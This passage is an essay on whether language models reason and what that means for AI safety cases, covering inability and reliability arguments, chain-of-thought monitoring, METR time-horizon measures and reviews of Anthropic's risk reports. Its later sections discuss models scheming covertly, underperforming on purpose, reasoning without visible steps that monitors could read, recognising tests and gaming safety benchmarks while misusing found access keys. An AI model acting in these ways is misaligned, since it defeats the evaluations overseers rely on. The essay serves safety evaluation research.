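There is still a case for avoiding the word "reasoning" for a while. Quanta Magazine recounts that McDermott, who complained about programs labelled "UNDERSTAND", suggested calling them something like "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that G0034 understood anything. "G0034 kept 97% accuracy when programming symbols changed meaning" is as informative as the same sentence with the model's real name. Adding "G0034 reasons" would give readers more information only if they could infer from it what to expect on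 some other test, and nobody can yet say what to expect for any particular model.

### People on the same tests

A definition of reasoning strict enough to exclude language models might exclude people too. In one common logic problem, the premises are that all flowers need water and that roses need water, and the conclusion is that roses are flowers. Many people accept the argument because the conclusion is true, even though it doesn't follow from the premises. In a 1983 British experiment, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones.

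People also reason better in familiar settings. In one task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choice is E and 7, but usually only about one in ten people make it. Most people succeed when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. The logic is identical in both versions, so people fail a test of invariance. GPT-4 showed a similar weakness when premises contradicted common sense.

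Grzankowski and colleagues give further parallels. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah, and early or small models did the same. In an old riddle, a father dies in a crash and the surgeon says of his injured son, "that boy is my son"; the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving this answer even when a version of the riddle said that the mother had died. People may be less likely to make that mistake, but it looks similar to the Moses one in that a familiar question brings up its usual answer too quickly.

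People also give unreliable accounts of how they reach their answers. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the one furthest to the right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. Claude was wrong in a comparable way when it claimed to have carried the 1 while adding 36 and 59. If reasoning required an accurate account of one's own steps, much of human thought wouldn't count as reasoning.

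*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to dismiss people's mistakes as slips of performance while counting every mistake by a model. If such slips are excusable, some of the models' mistakes should be excused too. If slips reveal more about competence than linguists usually assume, people's mistakes should also count, and people and models should be tested under matched conditions. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* points out that critics rarely examine human scores as closely as they examine machّines' results. Many experiments on reasoning in models include no human scores.

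A criterion that people regularly fail can't define reasoning in the ordinary sense, though it can still describe an ideal. Sceptics about models can reasonably reply that human failures may differ in kind. People who get the card problem wrong can usually see why once someone explains it, and they don't then fail at the next card. They also tend to do better with more time. Firestone notes that image-recognition programs have mistaken an overturned school bus for a snowplough, and accepts that some differences between people and machines remain after a fair comparison, as they did with Nim.

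The best evidence of such a difference in language models comes from the shuffled alphabets. But people can look back at the printed alphabet, and Millière and Rathkopf point out that keeping count may therefore be easier for them than for a model. They also warn against treating an unfamiliar method as a failure in itself, a mistake they call "mechanistic chauvinism". A strange error shows that a system works differently, but a critic who concludes that it doesn't reason would have to connect the error to something reasoning needs, such as applying a rule to new cases.

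### Right answers and right reasons

In the public dispute of 2026, Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that it is "more interesting and more productive" to discuss what models can do than to explain their successes away. This is a strong position for mathematics, because a computer has checked every line of the unit distance proof, and the theorem is true whatever went on inside the model. Mitchell grants the point for some uses. For example, Google's AlphaFold predicts protein structures from statistical associations that nobody fully understands, and it seems to work.

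The difficulty comes when nobody can check the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell takes a warning from Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. A psychologist found that the horse was responding to tiny movements that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. Hans was usually right, but only if the questioner already knew the answer, so his method was no use for finding an unknown one. Mitchell suggests studying models the way psychologists study babies and animals, whose minds researchers also can't explore simply by asking them questions.

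Kambhampati is concerned with how researchers explain what the models do. He accepts that the models achieve remarkable things, but thinks researchers have been too quick to credit them with abilities, and says that "a fake theory is worse than admitting that we don't have a theory". His own theory of approximate retrieval has to meet the same standard by predicting failures that actually occur. Bubeck's statement that the model reasons as a person would has to meet it too. A list of solved problems, however impressive, doesn't establish that statement, because it is a claim about the process.

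Millière and Rathkopf add that models can be "wrong for the wrong reasons", so examining how they reach their answers may raise an estimate of their abilities as easily as lower it. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning. Researchers on either side could test for this if they first agreed on the algorithm, the range of problems and how many mistakes to allow.

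## Which safety arguments depend on the answer

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it is likely to cause serious harm, whether or not it reasons. A structured argument that it is unlikely to do so in a given setting is called a safety case. Safety cases can use several kinds of argument, which need different properties:

- An **inability argument** holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. It needs an upper limit on what the model can do when someone prompts it well.
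- A **reliability argument** holds that a model will do its job properly wherever people use it. It needs invariance across those conditions.
- An **argument from reading the reasoning** holds that dangerous plans would show up in the chain of thought. It needs written steps that are necessary and informative.
- An **argument from good behaviour in testing** holds that the behaviour will carry over to real use. It needs evidence about generalisation.

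Inability depends on a model's best performance and reliability on its worst:

- Inability: the highest chance of success, over all prompts, is at most ε
- Reliability: the lowest chance of success, over all conditions of use, is at least 1 − δ

Suppose a model always succeeds with 70% of the ways of wording a task and always fails with the other 30%. If the task is harmful, anyone who finds a wording that works can get the model to do it. If the task is checking prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, some patients go unprotected. The model would not support an argument that it can't do the harmful task or an argument that it can be relied on to check prescriptions.

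### An inability argument, step by step

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, set out how such an argument works. By scheming, they mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They divide the risk into three parts:

- P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(it causes the outcome, if it does)

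With invented values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the risk is 0.001. Inability arguments try to show that the first or last factor is very small. Balesni and colleagues think any actual numbers would currently be unreliable, but find the division useful for organising the argument. Testers then proceed in four steps:

1. They map the capabilities that the harm requires. For example, breaking into a company's network might require finding a flaw in its software and writing code that exploits the flaw.
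2. They choose tasks that measure each capability.
3. They run the model on the tasks and estimate its chance of solving each one.
4. They combine these estimates into an overall probability.

If the model finds a flaw 40% of the time and can exploit a flaw 25% of the time, its chance of doing both is 10%, provided the two are independent. Testers rarely map these steps or state the probabilities.

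The argument also rests on four assumptions. The map must include every relevant capability, and there is no agreed way to check this. The tasks must cover the whole map, or failure on the existing tasks must reliably predict failure on the missing ones. The tasks must also resemble real use closely enough to predict the model's behavior there. Finally, the testers must have drawn out (elicited) something close to the model's best performance.

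The experiments on reasoning give reason to doubt the second and fourth assumptions. A model's result on one test has poorly predicted its result on another. GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 more than doubled when the prompt included worked examples, so a tester who stopped at the first score would have greatly underestimated the model's ability.

Balesni and colleagues recommend further training on correct solutions as part of elicitation, but even this can mislead testers. Suppose a model solves physics problems best by writing simulations, and the testers train it only on solutions derived with equations. It will try simulations less often, and its score may understate what it can do. A model might also underperform on purpose. One way to check is to read what it writes during the test, but then the inability argument depends on the argument from reading the reasoning.

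### Why "it only matches patterns" is no reassurance

A model that recalls a dangerous procedure can be as useful to an attacker as one that works it out. Balesni and colleagues point out that someone could train a model to insert security flaws into important software even if the model could not have devised the plan itself. Even if Kambhampati is right that language models do approximate retrieval, such a model would be no safer.

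The account offers little reassurance even about harms that require something new. A model can't retrieve a method that doesn't exist, but the unit distance proof shows that it can combine and adapt existing methods to reach a new result. It may be able to reach dangerous results the same way, whether or not we call that process reasoning.

Failures on altered questions are weak reassurance too, because the user can try again. If a model fails 30% of reworded questions and its attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts will succeed 91% of the time, and at least one of three 97% of the time. Repetition won't help if the model always fails on the same wording, but the user can change the wording. The user also has to recognise a success, which is easy for a program that either runs or doesn't and much harder for a long scientific argument.

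### The sceptics' best case

Brittleness matters more in long tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi, because even a small risk of error at each step adds up. Checking can prevent failure in some tasks, as it did for the puzzle with a million moves, but in the real world a mistake may be hard to notice or impossible to undo.

Test scores can also exaggerate what a model can do outside the test. Most benchmarks, like much reinforcement learning, rely on answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent acceleration it measured may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

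METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found direct evidence of this weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results support an inability argument for harms that take weeks of sound judgement, but only while the weaknesses last. That may not be long, because a small improvement in accuracy lets a model complete much longer tasks. A model that makes one error per 100 steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. Halving its error rate doubles that to about 138, even if it still solves problems in the same way.

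### Measuring ability by time

METR's best-known measure tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, regardless of how they complete them. As *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, researchers record how long human experts take to complete various tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is at a chosen level, usually 50%.

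This measure doesn't depend on how a model gets its result. If a model recalls in a minute what takes an expert a day to work out, the task still counts as a day long. That suits an inability argument, which is about whether the model can get the result. But contamination can distort the measure, because remembering the solution to one long task doesn't help with a different one.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra, who works at METR, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours of software work and that of Opus 4.6 at about 12. Cotra cautioned that the Opus 4.6 estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

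METR has since added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

A 50% horizon is not an upper limit, however. Models sometimes succeed at much longer tasks, and for a catastrophic harm even a small chance matters. A simple curve illustrates the difference:

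- P(success) = 1 / (1 + t / h)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the 50% horizon. If h is 27 hours, for example, the chance of success is 25% for an 81-hour task and 10% for a 243-hour task. It falls to 1% only at 2,673 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The real curve may be steeper or flatter, and testers would need very long tasks to find out.

Evaluators are already short of tasks that are hard enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still judged, using past trends and some information from Anthropic as well, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, make poor choices about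 what to measure.

### How much rests on ability

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* shows how a developer combines several of these arguments. Its case about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend, starts with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims concern how the models tend to behave and what would limit the harm if they behaved badly. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than it believes and that they might change suddenly as models grow.

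METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They also questioned the report's methodology, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither.

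Anthropic's case starts from limits on what its models can do, so the company has to make it again for each more capable model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review written with much greater access, suggests the margin may be narrow. It agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research.

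Reviewers can also reject an argument without rejecting its conclusion. Anthropic said in its February report that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim.

### Can a test be evidence of ability?

Inability arguments assume that a model's behaviour in a test is evidence of what it can do. Some critics of AI testing are wary of inferring mental abilities from behaviour, because people readily see minds in machines. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds a rule in the work of the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller and the psychologist Gary Marcus that would undermine the assumption. Under this rule, passing a test is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason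 to think the system has it, such as a connection between the system's words and things in the world.

Let H mean that a system has the ability, E that it passes the test, and A that it has the feature the theory requires. The symbol ¬ means "not". Rushing states the rule as four conditions:

1. P(H | E) = P(H): passing alone changes nothing.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A): passing counts in favour of the ability if the feature is present.
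3. P(H | ¬E, ¬A) < P(H | ¬A): failing counts against it if the feature is absent.
4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E): the feature strengthens the case when a system passes.

Together, these imply that P(A | ¬E) is greater than P(A | E), so a system that fails is more likely to have the feature than one that passes. In Rushing's example, a rubbish bin would be more likely to have grounded symbols because it doesn't answer questions.

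We can check this with invented numbers. The table gives the chance that a system has the ability.

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 90% | 60% |
| Lacks the feature | 30% | 10% |

If 10% of the systems that pass have the feature, then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36% of them have the ability. By the first condition, 36% of the systems that fail must also have the ability. This requires 52% of the failing systems to have the feature, since 0.52 × 60% + 0.48 × 10% = 36%.

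The proof works, but few sceptics need a rule as strong as the first condition. They could say only that passing is very weak evidence. Rushing argues that this usually leads to the same absurdity, or else requires passing to be very common, but a sceptic can avoid both. Suppose ten of 1,000 systems have the feature, and nine of those ten pass, along with 297 of the other 990. A system that passes then has about a 3% chance of having the feature, compared with 1% before the test and 0.1% after a failure. Passing is therefore only slight evidence of the ability, if the ability hardly ever occurs without the feature. Failing is no evidence of the feature, and fewer than a third of the systems pass.

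Rushing's mathematics allows for such cases, but only as exceptions. These cases seem close to what the sceptics believe, which is that many systems pass without having what matters. So Rushing's argument refutes the claim that behaviour is no evidence, but not the claim that it is weak evidence.

Another of Rushing's points matters more for safety. A person's current confidence in a claim should equal the average of their confidence after each possible test result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability and a 50% chance that it will pass a test for it. If a fail would lower their estimate that the model has the ability to 10%, a pass must raise it to 50%. A sceptic therefore can't treat failures as reassuring and dismiss every success.

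Many safety tests don't require researchers to infer anything about a model's mind. If a model breaks into a test network, that shows it can do so, whether or not it understands what it is doing.

### Reliability across the conditions of use

An argument that a model is reliable requires only that its method work under all the conditions the job will involve, whether or not the model reasons in any deep sense. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit. A model that adds this way could be trusted in a job that involves only two-digit sums.

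Ordinary testing provides limited assurance even when a model makes no mistakes. If a model passes all of n randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 3,000 passes, the rate could still be about one in a thousand, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use.

Tests of invariance check part of that assumption by varying details that shouldn't matter. The most useful score is the share of questions a model gets right in every version. GPT-5.4 became less accurate on questions about very long lines of people when only the description changed, which would be a serious warning for any job that involves such descriptions. But no set of variations covers everything users will type.

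### What a reader of the reasoning needs

Monitoring a chain of thought for signs of danger doesn't require its steps to be valid, because a badly reasoned plan to cause harm is still a warning. But monitoring works only if the model has to write the plan down and the text reveals it. Experiments have found exceptions to both conditions. For example, models have solved hard problems without visible steps and given answers influenced by hints that the chain of thought never mentions.

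Researchers can test the first condition by comparing what a model can do with and without written steps. If planning a particular harm would take a person ten hours, and without writing the model can do only what a person could do in a few minutes, the developer has some margin of safety. That margin shrinks as models get better at unwritten reasoning. Balesni and colleagues think that reading a model's output would not be enough if the model could reason about scheming without producing any text.

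### When a model has memorised the safety test

Memorisation weakens safety arguments that predict a model's behaviour from its good answers, because a memorised answer shows little about how the model will behave elsewhere. It matters less for arguments about harmful procedures, which still work when a model has memorised them.

A safety test might check whether an AI assistant leaves a colleague's password alone when it finds it while tidying files. If the test, or articles discussing it, appeared in the training data, the assistant may pass because it has learned the expected response, but still misuse an access key it finds while repairing a database. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report results on.

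Ulurmak and Kurban connect this problem with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target. A model's safety score can improve while its behaviour outside the test remains uncertain. They also found no single, broad safety test that researchers apply consistently to the leading models, which makes different developers' evidence hard to compare.

Researchers could adapt the methods for detecting memorised mathematics to safety tests. They could write a private set of new tests that match the public ones in difficulty, as Zhang's team did for GSM8K, and see whether models behave worse on them. They could also pair each test with one in which the usual safe response is wrong. For example, if the first test checks whether an assistant leaves a colleague's password alone, the second could have the colleague ask the assistant to use the password to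 restore a backup. An assistant that has only learned to leave passwords alone will fail the second test.

New tests would not solve the whole problem, because a model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the question. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its report and says such awareness may be more common than it believes. Anthropic also argues from experience with earlier models, but that argument requires good behaviour to carry over from one model to the next, as well as from tests to actual use.

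| Argument | Property needed | Best available test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do the harmful thing | an upper limit on its success when well prompted | tasks that measure dangerous capabilities, after thorough elicitation | existing tasks may be too easy to reveal the limit |
| The model will work reliably | invariance across the conditions of use | many equivalent versions of each task, scored by how often the model gets all of them right | the versions cover only some of the conditions in real use |
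| Dangerous plans will show in its reasoning | written steps that are necessary and informative | the same tasks with and without written steps, plus hints whose influence researchers can trace | results may not hold for the next model |
| Good behaviour in tests will carry over | generalisation to new situations | private, newly written safety tests, some of which make the usual safe response wrong | the model may recognise that it is being tested |
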